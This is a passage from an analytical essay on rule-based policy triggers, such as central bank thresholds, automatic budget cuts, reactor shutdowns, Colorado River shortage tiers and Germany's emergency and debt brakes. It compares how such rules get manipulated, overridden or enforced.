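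Unemployment fell much faster than either central bank had forecast. In the United States this was partly because people had stopped looking for work, which lowers the unemployment rate without creating jobs. British firms hired quickly while output per worker hardly grew. In February 2014, when the latest unemployment figure was 7.1 per cent, the Bank of England replaced its threshold with guidance based on a wider assessment of unused capacity in the economy. The Federal Reserve replaced its threshold with a broad list of indicators in March, when unemployment was 6.7 per cent.

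Both central banks kept their literal promise, which was only that rates would not rise before unemployment reached the threshold. Both had also said that crossing it would not automatically bring a rise. The Federal Reserve eventually raised rates in December 2015, with unemployment at about 5 per cent, and the Bank of England did so in November 2017. But anyone who had used the threshold to predict when rates would rise was left with much vaguer guidance.

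### Telling honest revision from evasion

People sometimes change a measure because they have learned that it was a poor one. The timing helps show whether that is the reason. A change made well before the indicator reaches the threshold, or after the episode is over, is less suspect than one made when the old definition is about to have unwelcome consequences for the people changing it. It also matters who proposes the change and whether outsiders can still see the indicator calculated the old way. If they can, they can work out what the original rule would have required and judge the reasons for abandoning it.

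Germany's treatment of East German industrial debt shows why it can matter who proposes leaving something out of a measure. In 1995 the federal government took over 204 billion marks of debt from the agency that had run former East German companies. According to von Hagen and Wolff, the German statistics office wanted to count this in the deficit as well as the debt. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected that it should not count against Germany under the criteria for joining the euro, and Eurostat agreed. The argument that the debt came from earlier years was reasonable, but the minister who made it was responsible for the deficit in question.

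| Change | Timing | Who proposed it | Can outsiders still see the old reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany keeps the East German debt out of its 1995 deficit | Before the decision on who could join the euro | The finance minister, over the statistics office's view | Partly, through the debt figures |
| American exchanges lower their circuit-breaker thresholds in 2013 | Almost three years after a sudden crash failed to trigger the old ones | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Yes, from public share prices |
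| The Bank of England drops its 7% threshold in 2014 | With unemployment at 7.1% | The committee that had made the promise | Yes, from the national statistics office |
| The SEC removes the 30% line for blocking withdrawals in 2023 | Three years after the run | The SEC, with support from the industry | Yes, funds still publish their liquid share |

The Bank of England does badly on timing and on who proposed the change. But the unemployment figures stayed public, the forecast error was obvious, and inflation stayed below the Bank's 2 per cent target for most of the next two years. Those facts support its claim that unemployment had become a poor guide to when to raise rates. An institution that revises a measure honestly can therefore still show some of these warning signs, and it should expect to give outsiders more evidence when the timing suits it.

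### Defences

Using several indicators makes manipulation harder, but the way a rule combines them matters. Suppose each of two indicators catches 90 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless occasions, and their errors are independent. If crossing either threshold is enough, the trigger catches 99 per cent of hazards but gives a false alarm on 19 per cent of harmless occasions. If both must be crossed, the figures fall to 81 and 1 per cent. Anyone who wants to avoid the response then has to manipulate only one indicator. A less burdensome option is to use the additional indicator as a check. For example, a fiscal rule could require an outside audit whenever a country's debt rises by much more than its deficits for several years in a row. The audit would uncover an innocent explanation like Finland's without penalizing the country.

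Data from outside the responsible ministry are another defence. After the Greek revisions, the EU changed its law in July 2010 to let Eurostat examine the sources behind national statistics and how officials compile them. According to the European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011), Eurostat visited Greece several times that year, and by November considered the revised data as reliable as those of other EU countries. Independent forecasts also help. Frankel and Schreger found that forecasts were less biased in euro countries where a fiscal council produced them.

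People who report unwelcome figures also need protection. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's new statistical authority, received a two-year prison sentence for not putting the corrected deficit and debt figures for 2006 to 2009 to a vote. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) said he had followed the European code on professional independence. Greece's supreme court annulled his conviction in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). Officials elsewhere who saw what happened to him have less reason to publish figures their government dislikes.

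To deal with redefinition, a rule can freeze changes to how the measure is calculated when it is near the trigger. The cod rule could bar new estimation methods from raising the official figure until the following season once the estimated stock is below 120,000 tonnes. In the meantime, the scientists would publish the old and new estimates side by side. The freeze should apply only to changes that make the figure look better, since a ban on all changes would also have blocked the corrections that revealed Greece's true deficit. There should be an exception for obvious errors, such as a survey carried out with a torn net, but an outside scientific body should approve it rather than the ministry.

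Finally, people gain less from a small distortion of the measure when the response changes gradually. Under the original cod rule, raising the estimate from 99,000 to 101,000 tonnes saves the whole season. If the permitted catch instead rose evenly from zero at a stock of 50,000 tonnes to its full level at 150,000, the same increase would add only 2 per cent of the full catch. Some temptation would remain, because a higher estimate would bring a small gain anywhere in that range, and the public may find a slightly inflated quota harder to notice than an open fishery that should be closed. Some responses, such as halting a market, are hard to divide. For those, the rule's writers can use a few steps, starting with a mild one and spaced far enough apart that people have no reason to rush.

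## Choosing a response that can be carried out

A good indicator and an independent determination achieve little if nobody is willing to carry out the mandated response. People may override it because the total loss is too large, because the loss is concentrated on one organised group, or because it comes too suddenly for people to prepare. The United States budget is useful for comparing these explanations because Congress has repeatedly scheduled automatic spending cuts and then had to decide whether to let them happen.

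### Deficit targets, 1985 to 1990

In December 1985, with the federal deficit at 5.1 per cent of GDP, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the act set a ceiling on the deficit that fell to zero over six years. If the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion above the ceiling, the president had to order a "sequester", an automatic spending cut that would remove the entire excess. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, by a uniform percentage within each half. Social Security pensions, Medicaid and food stamps were exempt, and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, could lose only 1 or 2 per cent. The remaining programmes therefore faced larger cuts.

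| Fiscal year | Ceiling set in 1985 ($ billion) | Ceiling set in 1987 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | |
| 1987 | 144 | |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | | 28 |
| 1993 | | 0 |

Senator Phil Gramm said in 2011 that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He wanted the threat of a sequester to force a compromise, which is a reason to make the response unpleasant. But a threat only works if people expect someone to carry it out.

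The first cut, in March 1986, was $11.7 billion, less than 5 per cent of the affected spending. That July the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The comptroller general, who runs Congress's audit agency, had the final say on the size of the cut, and the Court held that an official of the legislative branch could not compel the president to act. Congress voted to keep the 1986 cut anyway. In 1987 it met the Court's objection by letting the president's Office of Management and Budget decide the size of the cut. Congress also raised the ceilings and put off a balanced budget by two years. The new ceilings hardly fell until after the 1988 election, and then had to fall by $36 billion a year.

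The cut for fiscal 1988 took effect briefly before Congress rescinded it, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. By October 1990 OMB was forecasting a deficit of $147.3 billion for the coming year, against a ceiling of $64 billion. The law therefore required cuts of 34.7 per cent to defence programmes and 31.6 per cent to other non-exempt programmes. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. The threat of cuts had helped to produce a compromise, as Gramm intended, but the compromise also replaced the rule.

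The new rule, the Budget Enforcement Act, capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required new tax and benefit laws, taken together, not to increase the deficit. A recession could no longer trigger a cut by itself. If spending in a category exceeded its cap, the cut would fall on that category. Congress extended these controls twice, then ended the requirement on tax and benefit laws in December 2002 by setting the recorded balances to zero.

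### Postponed cuts to doctors' fees

In 1997 Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula for the fees that Medicare pays doctors. It lowered fees if cumulative spending on doctors' services exceeded a target linked to economic growth. Doctors took a cut of 4.8 per cent in 2002. Congress then postponed every further cut, acting 17 times, sometimes for only a month or two. Most of the postponements left the target unchanged, so the next cut had to make up for the postponed ones. The cut due grew from about 4 per cent in 2006 to 21 per cent in 2010 and 27 per cent in 2012. In April 2015, with a cut of 21 per cent due, Congress repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

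Postponing one cut can lead Congress to postpone the next. Suppose the pain of a cut grows with the square of its size, because a medical practice can absorb a small cut by economising but has to turn patients away after a large one. A 5 per cent cut then causes 25 units of pain, and a 10 per cent cut causes 100. If Congress will tolerate 60 units before it breaks the rule, it will make a 5 per cent cut every year. But if it skips a year because of an election, a 10 per cent cut is due the next year, and Congress will skip that one too.

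The size of the cut seems to have mattered more than who bore it. Doctors are well organised, and they had a fair complaint about the formula, which imposed the same cut on those who ordered few tests as on those who ordered many. But they were also organised in 2002, when a cut took effect. Since 2013, under a different law, they and other Medicare providers have taken a 2 per cent cut, which Congress suspended during the pandemic and then restored.

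### Pay-as-you-go cuts since 2010

In 2010 Congress again required tax and benefit laws to pay for themselves. The Office of Management and Budget keeps two running totals of the average yearly cost of new laws, one over five years and one over ten. If either total shows a net cost for the budget year when Congress ends its session, the president must order cuts to cover it. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) found that no president has ever had to order such cuts. Between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept all or part of the cost of 82 laws out of the totals, and it reset the totals to zero five times. These steps removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year total.

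The largest reset came in November 2025, four months after Congress passed President Trump's main tax and spending law. OMB put the cost of the year's legislation at $2.6 trillion through 2030. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimates that this would have added $529 billion to the first year's total but led to cuts of at most $200 billion, less than two-fifths of the amount due, because much federal spending is exempt and Medicare could lose no more than 4 per cent. Congress avoided the cuts with a clause in a government funding bill. Office of Management and Budget (2026) reported in January that no cut was necessary, and its June update also put the potential cut at zero.

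These sums were enormous, but Congress had also reset the totals when little was at stake. In 2019 it removed a balance of only $7.7 billion, and in 2018 it removed a net saving. Keeping the response small therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be carried out if one sentence in a must-pass bill can override it. The law may still have had some effect. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, says in *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* that the law stopped many bills from being considered. That is plausible but hard to check, because an abandoned bill leaves no vote to count.

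### The cuts that happened in 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 gave a bipartisan committee until that November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. Like Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, the act was meant to frighten both parties into a deal, in this case by taking half the cuts from defence and half from other programmes. The committee failed to agree, and Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced them, but they took effect on 1 March 2013.

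They removed about $85 billion of spending authority for that fiscal year, close to the amount that Congress avoided cutting in 1990. But the economy was nearly three times as large in dollar terms, and most of the affected programmes lost 5 to 8 per cent, compared with about a third under the 1990 cut. It also helped that the cuts would happen by default unless both chambers and the president agreed on an alternative, and the parties disagreed about whether that alternative should include higher taxes.

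Congress made an exception when the harm became highly visible. In April the Federal Aviation Administration began putting air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within a week Congress had voted to let the agency move money from elsewhere to keep them at work. It made no such exception for people who lost preschool places or housing support. Congress later raised the limits on annual spending in four deals, but it has repeatedly prolonged the cuts to Medicare and some other benefit programmes, which now run through fiscal 2033, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

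### The Davis-Besse reactor

Nuclear operators routinely shut down reactors that exceed the operating limits in their licences. A regulator finds it harder to order one company to shut down a reactor on a suspicion. In 2001 inspectors at several American reactors found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

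Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff wrote that the company had not given enough information to justify the delay. Samuel Collins, the head of reactor regulation, drafted an order stating that "a potentially hazardous condition exists" and requiring a shutdown by 31 December. The staff told the commissioners that it intended to issue the order.

On 28 November FirstEnergy brought a revised risk assessment to a public meeting, then offered to shut down on 16 February and take additional precautions until then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff's own account, *Status of the Staff's Review of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's (FENOC's) Bulletin*, acknowledged that the risk exceeded the normally acceptable guidelines but concluded that it was not an undue risk to the public. The NRC never issued the order, and FirstEnergy got 47 of the 90 extra days it had wanted.

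In early March, during the inspection, the company reported a large cavity in the reactor head. Boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten away the steel. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, all 165 mm of carbon steel was gone at that spot, leaving only 6.35 mm of stainless steel lining. The lining had not broken, though it was never meant to hold the reactor's pressure alone. There had been earlier signs. GAO (2004) reproduces a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head that the NRC's inspector at the plant saw in 2000. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and in 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the head.

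According to the construction magazine ENR, the NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. In a letter, the agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and argued that FirstEnergy's agreement to shut down in February had made the order unnecessary (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003).

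That defence is weak, because the staff had drafted the order to get a shutdown by December, and the agreement didn't provide one. But the staff did not know about the cavity, and the risk assessment they accepted relied on information from a company that was misleading them. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from concern about cost and how much from misplaced confidence in the company's figures. An unplanned shutdown was also all-or-nothing, so the date was the easiest thing to bargain over.

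### Shortage tiers on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. In 2007, after several years of drought, the federal government and the states agreed on how to share any shortage in the lower half of the basin. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, would project the level of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, for the following 1 January, and that projection would determine the year's cuts. The cuts were measured in acre-feet (one acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons).

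| Projected level of Lake Mead | Arizona's cut | Nevada's cut | California's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 feet or lower | 320,000 | 13,000 | None |
| Below 1,050 feet | 400,000 | 17,000 | None |
| Below 1,025 feet | 480,000 | 20,000 | None |

A further agreement in 2019 deepened the cuts and added some for California at lower reservoir levels. In August 2021 the projection fell below 1,075 feet for the first time, and the cuts began in January 2022, with Arizona losing 18 per cent of its allocation. Duhownik reports in *Arizona water use up in the air pending Nevada lawsuit* that the canal serving Phoenix and Tucson stopped deliveries to most of its non-tribal farmland. The government has imposed cuts every year since, and Arizona's cut for 2026 is again 18 per cent, according to AP's *Arizona, Nevada and Mexico will again get less Colorado River water*.

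Nobody blocked these cuts, even though the farmers bore heavy losses. They had known for years that they would lose water first, and Arizona had arranged money and substitute water to reduce the harm. The state also had a weak legal position, because it had accepted in 1968 that its canal would lose water before California did. Agreeing on shares early therefore helped, but the agreement confirmed an order of priority that already existed.

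But the cuts were too small. In June 2022 the head of the Bureau of Reclamation said that water users needed to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet a year. That year's cuts, including Mexico's, came to about 0.6 million. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) says that the actions of the past two decades were not "sufficiently robust" to stop the reservoirs falling. In August 2026 Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the next reservoir upstream, together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

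The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states missed several deadlines to agree on new ones. On 21 August the department imposed its own. For 2027 and 2028 the three lower states must take 1.25 million acre-feet a year less than their normal 7.5 million. Arizona loses 760,000 of that, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. The Lower Division States (2026) had offered exactly those amounts in May. The total cut is two and a half times the largest in the 2007 table, and the department could impose much larger cuts in later years. Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026) reports that the department's environmental study considered cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year.

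Nobody has agreed on how to divide those larger cuts. The ten-year framework sets a maximum but no shares, and it imposes no new cuts on the four upstream states. The automatic tiers are also gone. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) requires the interior secretary to consult the states if Lake Mead is projected to fall below 1,010 feet, but it specifies no further cut.

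Nevada sued on 24 August, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. Both had accepted the cuts for the next two years in their own proposal. They object to much deeper cuts that could take up to 71 per cent of Nevada's allocation, and to the lack of any contribution from upstream. The federal government must respond by 10 December, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026).

### Which kind of cost matters most

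| Response due | Loss to those affected | Who would bear it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut, 1986 | Under 5% | Many programmes | Carried out |
| Budget cut, fiscal 1991 | About a third | Many programmes | Replaced by a negotiated plan |
| Doctors' fees, 2002 | 4.8% | One organised group | Carried out |
| Doctors' fees, 2010 to 2015 | 20% or more | The same group | Postponed, then repealed |
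| Budget cut, 2013 | Mostly 5–8% | Many programmes | Carried out two months late, later softened |
| Davis-Besse shutdown, 2001 | All output until inspection | One company | Delayed by 47 days |
| Arizona's river water, 2022 | 18% | Mainly farmers | Carried out |

In the budget cases, the loss as a share of what people had before is a better guide to whether a cut will hold than the total in dollars. An override is more likely when the loss is concentrated on an organised group, and Congress acted quickly in the case of the air traffic controllers, where the harm was visible. But doctors and Arizona's farmers both took concentrated losses. The farmers' loss was much larger than the budget cuts that Congress avoided by 2006, when doctors faced a reduction of about 4 per cent, so no single percentage separates the responses that people will accept from those they won't.

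Suddenness probably explains part of the difference. Arizona had 14 years' notice of the tiers and several months' notice of each year's cut, whereas FirstEnergy would have had about a month. Notice alone is not enough, since Congress knew about the deficit ceilings years ahead and used the time to raise them. Arizona's farmers also had the means to prepare, including wells and money. These are only a few well-known cases, and in most of them the largest cuts were large because someone had already postponed smaller ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of a cut's size from the effect of an earlier override.

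### Steps, shares and arrears

The safest lesson is to divide a large response into steps, beginning early enough for the first one to be small. A rule's writers should work out what response would contain the worst hazard they consider plausible, and make that the top step. The river's negotiators agreed on steps that the states could accept, but the reservoirs kept falling. If a hazard grows faster than the steps can follow, a single large response may be unavoidable.

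The parties should settle who loses what at every step before they know when the cuts will come. For the cod rule, that means agreeing in advance how to divide a reduced catch among the ports and setting aside money in good years for crews. Exempting a powerful group makes agreement easier, but each exemption increases everyone else's losses, and too many can leave the response unable to cover the amount due, as in 2025.

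Postponed cuts should not add up to one large cut. Cancelling them would reward delay, so a better rule caps the additional cut in any year and spreads the rest over later years. With a cap of 5 per cent, Congress in the earlier example would still face a bearable cut after skipping a year, but would have to continue the cuts for longer. This works for a fee formula, where the postponed cuts are only accounting entries. Water already taken from a reservoir and fish already caught are gone, so a missed cut in water use or fishing may require a larger one the next year, even if it exceeds the cap.

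Some responses, such as a reactor shutdown, cannot be divided into smaller ones, but preparation can still reduce their cost. For example, a regulator could require every operator to keep replacement power under contract, so that an unplanned inspection costs less and the operator has less reason to bargain over the date.

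## Choosing the legal form

Even an affordable response may never happen if nobody is bound to carry it out. The cod rule could be a minister's public pledge, an agreement among the governments that share the stock, an act of parliament or an article of the constitution. The legal form affects who can change the rule, how fast, and whether anyone can go to court if the minister leaves the fishery open.

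Lawyers call the binding forms hard law and the rest soft law. In an influential 2000 article, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge a rule's hardness by whether it is legally binding, how precise it is, and whether an outside body has the power to interpret and apply it. A rule can be hard in one respect and soft in another. The Pressler amendment, for example, was binding, but in practice nobody outside the government checked the president's certification.

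| Form | Who can change it | How fast | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Whoever made it | The same day | Usually nobody |
| Agreement between governments | The parties together, though any of them can simply not act on it | One meeting | Usually nobody, unless the parties accept a court's jurisdiction |
| Statute | The legislature | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | People whom it burdens, and others if the law allows it |
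| Constitution | Usually a large majority of the legislature, sometimes with a referendum | Weeks if the majority exists, otherwise perhaps never | Whoever the constitution names, such as a minority in parliament |

The right to sue is often one-sided. A boat owner who loses a season's income can usually challenge a closure, but someone who wants the fishery closed may have no right to sue, because the decline of a fish stock does not injure any particular person in the way courts usually require.

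### Germany's emergency brake

Germany tried the same trigger in two legal forms within two months. Its 16 states carry out infection control, and *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis* explains that they adopted their own lockdowns and contact restrictions under the federal infection law. On 3 March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the state premiers agreed on an "emergency brake" to accompany a gradual reopening. If new COVID-19 cases over seven days stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a state or region, it would return to the stricter rules that had applied until 7 March. The German Federal Government's *Emergency brake to be rigorously applied* reports that the leaders renewed the promise later that month, and each state was to adapt its own regulations from 29 March.

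Several German states did not adopt the brake as agreed. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest state, the rules had a separate category, "with test option", for districts above 100, where shops could stay open to customers with a negative test. The state also relaxed its limit on gatherings over Easter, according to Land NRW's *Die wichtigsten Änderungen der Corona-Schutzverordnung ab dem 29. März 2021 im Überblick* (2021). "Some states are doing it, others are not yet doing it," Merkel said in an interview quoted in Medical Xpress' *Merkel urges errant German states to stick to virus plan* (2021). Three days later, the premiers of Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg wrote to their colleagues, urging them to carry out what they had all agreed.

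On 7 April, 211 of Germany's 412 districts were above the brake's threshold, according to *Faktenblatt Corona*, a fact sheet from the association of towns and municipalities (DStGB). This count can't be used to work out a compliance rate, because each state had written its own version of the brake. A district that kept its shops open to tested customers could obey its state's regulation while departing from the national agreement.

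The federal parliament then passed a statute. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021), the cabinet approved it on 13 April and restrictions began on 24 April. Once a district had been above 100 for three days, a curfew from 10 pm to 5 am, contact limits and other restrictions applied there from the second day after, without any state government having to sign anything. They ended after five working days below 100. On 28 April, 334 districts were above 100 by DStGB's count, and the restrictions applied in every one that had met the three-day condition. State officials still had to announce where the restrictions were in force. On 25 May, for example, MAGS NRW (2021), North Rhine-Westphalia's health ministry, listed Dortmund as subject to them.

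Under the statute, every district therefore complied, but residents did not necessarily obey. Follmer, Herter and colleagues (2021), in *Einschätzungen zum Pandemieverlauf*, tracked the phones of about 2,000 volunteers and found that people moved around more as the restrictions dragged on. Curfews seemed to make little difference. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and their movements are only a rough guide to their contacts.

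The fall in infections after the federal brake took effect is weak evidence for hard law. The national case rate fell from 160 on 21 April to 96.5 on 14 May, and *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* found that infections went from rising to falling in every age group after the brake took effect. But the brake brought no significant additional change in Hamburg, which had imposed a curfew and strict contact limits three weeks earlier. This suggests that the measures mattered more than the type of law behind them, though Hamburg is only one city. Germany was also vaccinating its older residents and expanding rapid testing, and *Starker Effekt von Schnelltests* (2023), a modelling study of four states, attributes a strong effect to the testing. Brandenburg had tightened its own brake on 19 April, before the federal law applied. The change in adherence is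 better evidence for hard law, but the statute changed the default as well as the legal form. A statute that merely instructed the states to issue regulations might have worked less well.

People who objected could still sue, but had fewer chances to win. An administrative court had struck down Hanover's curfew under the state rules in early April, but only the Federal Constitutional Court could strike down the federal statute. It refused in May to suspend the curfew. The law expired on 30 June, as planned, and in November 2021 the court rejected the complaints against the curfew, the contact limits and the school closures. *Federal pandemic emergency brake I* (2021) accepted that a statute could impose such restrictions without a further official decision, but reserved extensive curfews for "situations involving extreme danger".

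### The Baltic 5% rule

The EU's plan for Baltic cod, herring and sprat is hard law in most respects. Ministers and the European Parliament adopted it together in 2016 as a binding regulation. Article 4(6) requires ministers to set catches so that a stock has less than a 5 per cent chance of falling below its limit, the size at which it may no longer produce enough young fish. ICES, the scientific body that advises on catches, estimates that chance every year.

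In 2023 herring stocks in the central Baltic and the Gulf of Bothnia were so low that the European Commission proposed banning boats from targeting them. That October, ministers instead allowed catches of 40,368 tonnes in the central Baltic, 43 per cent less than the year before, and 55,000 tonnes in the Gulf of Bothnia, 31 per cent less. Stockholm University's *Weakening the management of Baltic fisheries* points out that, under the catch ranges ICES presented, each stock had more than a 20 per cent chance of being below the limit in 2025.

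In December 2023 ministers called for the rule, Article 4(6), to be deleted, and the Commission proposed deleting it. The Parliament refused to treat the proposal as urgent and never prepared a report on it. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. But the rule was now affecting more stocks, and many governments kept asking for changes. The Baltic Sea Centre's *Q&A* (2026) reports that by June 2026 ministers were again trying to amend or remove the rule.

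The quotas stayed in force throughout 2024, and boats fished under them. The Commission, the Parliament and national governments can all take the Council of Ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. But most of the governments had agreed to the quotas, and the Commission was proposing to delete the clause. An environmental group must normally ask the Council to review its own decision before going to court, and a case can outlast a one-year quota. An Irish environmental group challenged catch limits for 2020, and the Court of Justice upheld them in January 2024, four years after they took effect.

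One fair complaint about the clause is that it can close a fishery whose stock is still above the limit, with heavy losses for crews. But a study for the European Parliament (2025) concluded that the plan's main rules were already unsuitable for protecting depleted stocks, and that deleting the clause would weaken the rules further. Ministers could have argued for a better rule before setting the quotas, but they set the quotas first.

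### Germany's debt brake

Since 2009 Germany's constitution has limited the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. In early 2022 a new government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund so it could spend the money in later years without counting it against the limit.

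The constitution lets a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, challenge a law. The opposition Christian Democrats had enough seats, and 197 of them did so. On 15 November 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled the transfer. It found that the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending related to the pandemic, that emergency borrowing rights for one year could not be saved for later years, and that parliament had amended the 2021 budget after 2021 had ended.

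In the last weeks of 2023, the government declared an emergency for that year to cover the gap. Its parties argued over the next budgets until the coalition collapsed in November 2024. The Christian Democrats won the election in February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake, then agreed with the Social Democrats on 4 March to loosen it. Their amendment exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP, allowed €500 billion of borrowing for infrastructure, and let the states run small deficits.

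Amending the constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Parties that might have blocked the change were about to hold more than a third of the Bundestag's seats, so supporters recalled the outgoing members, who passed the amendment on 18 March by 512 votes to 206. The upper house, the Bundesrat, approved it three days later, 16 months after the court's ruling and 17 days after the two parties made their deal.

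### Whether binding law forces an override into the open

Advocates of hard law usually argue that it makes governments amend a rule openly instead of quietly breaking it, which takes longer and is visible to voters. The debt brake fits this argument well. The transfer of €60 billion was an accounting manoeuvre that few voters would have noticed. After the court stopped it, politicians who wanted to borrow more had to win a public vote and explain why they had changed their minds. But the court only enforced the limit as it stood, so it could not stop a large enough majority from changing it.

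In the Baltic, ministers set the quotas despite the rule and sought the amendment afterwards. They did so publicly, so hard law made the departure easy to identify. But the ministers bound by the rule were also responsible for applying it, and nobody with an easy route to court had much interest in suing them. In Germany, the opposition had the right to sue and a political reason to do so. The emergency brake needed no such opponent, because its measures applied without anyone having to enforce the rule against a state government.

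Few American voters will know when Congress cancels automatic budget cuts through a clause in a long funding bill, as it did in 2025, even though the vote is public.

How long an amendment takes depends mainly on whether its supporters need the consent of someone who disagrees. The Baltic clause survived the first proposal to delete it because the Parliament would not cooperate, while Germany changed its constitution within weeks once the necessary parties agreed. A rule's writers should therefore ask which opponents of a repeal could block it, and whether they are likely to keep that power.

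### The case for soft law

Governments can often adopt soft law sooner because they do not need to settle who will enforce it. Merkel and the premiers agreed on the emergency brake at one meeting, seven weeks before the federal version took effect. A legal battle between ministers and the Parliament over who had the power to decide on the Baltic plan delayed it until 2016, according to Stockholm University's *Those are our rules, and if you don’t like them*. But adopting a rule sooner matters less if the response it calls for still does not happen. A government with a majority and an urgent reason can also make hard law quickly. The German statute took only 11 days from cabinet approval to the first restrictions.

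Governments may also accept stricter commitments when nobody can sue them for falling short. In 1987, environment ministers from North Sea countries declared that they would halve the nutrients reaching the sea's vulnerable areas by 1995, a more specific commitment than any in their binding conventions. The countries broadly achieved the cut for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen. The emergency brake is a counterexample, because the statute imposed a curfew that the states had previously been free to leave out.

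The best argument for soft law is that people can correct it easily. On 22 March 2021 the German leaders also agreed to shut almost everything for five days over Easter. Lawyers and employers immediately asked how the plan would work, and Merkel withdrew it two days later, calling it her mistake. Correcting a statute would have required another act of parliament. Local variation can be useful too. *Federalism in times of crisis* finds that the strictness of the states' rules followed infections over time, and that their governments' ideology had only a moderate influence. Some states that departed from the agreement may have been responding to local conditions.

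Soft law therefore suits much the same cases as deciding what to do when the situation arises, such as an unfamiliar hazard. For example, AI developers' safety frameworks began as pledges, and some laws now require companies to publish them.

A rule can also have a non-binding trial period with a fixed end. The fisheries ministry might follow the cod rule as a published policy for two seasons, reporting every departure and the reason for it, before parliament decides whether to make it law. If it does, the statute should fix the duty to close the fishery and the committee's role, but let the committee correct its methods without a new act. It should also give both boat owners and conservation groups the right to sue, and set a deadline so that the court rules before the season ends.

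## Writing the escape clause, the override procedure and the default

If the cod rule becomes law, it will also apply in years when closing the fishery would be a mistake, as in the torn survey net example. Without an escape clause, the minister would have to either obey a bad order or break the law. But if the clause is too easy to use, the minister will invoke it whenever a closure is unpopular.

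### A price for breaking the rule

One solution is to allow the override but attach a penalty to using it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little to help when a shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a fixed penalty if it does. After a small shock, dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes, but after an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way.

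The inflation example from the first section shows how to set the price. Let s be a shock that raises the surprise inflation the government wants from 4 to 4 + s, and suppose people expect zero inflation. Keeping the rule then brings a loss of (4 + s)²/2. The best inflation rate on the day is (4 + s)/3, which cuts the loss to (4 + s)²/3, so the gain from breaking the rule is

(4 + s)²/6

With no shock, the government gains 2.67 from breaking the rule. If the penalty for breaking it is 6, the government will do so only when an upward shock exceeds 2. With a penalty of 2 it would break the rule even in ordinary years, and with a penalty of 20 it would do so only when the shock exceeded about 7.

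People who know about the clause will expect some inflation, however, which increases the government's gain from breaking the rule. If they expect a rate of e, the gain becomes (4 + s + e)²/6. Suppose a shock of 4 arrives one year in ten, with none in other years. If people trust the government to break the rule only in shock years, they expect inflation of about 0.28 per cent. The gain in an ordinary year is then 3.05, and the government keeps the rule. If they think it will break the rule every year, they expect 2.2 per cent. The ordinary-year gain is then 6.41, which exceeds the penalty for breaking the rule, so the government breaks it as they expected. A penalty of 7 would prevent this and still allow an override in a shock year, when the gain is about 11. The penalty should therefore be well above what a trusted government would gain by breaking the rule in an ordinary year.

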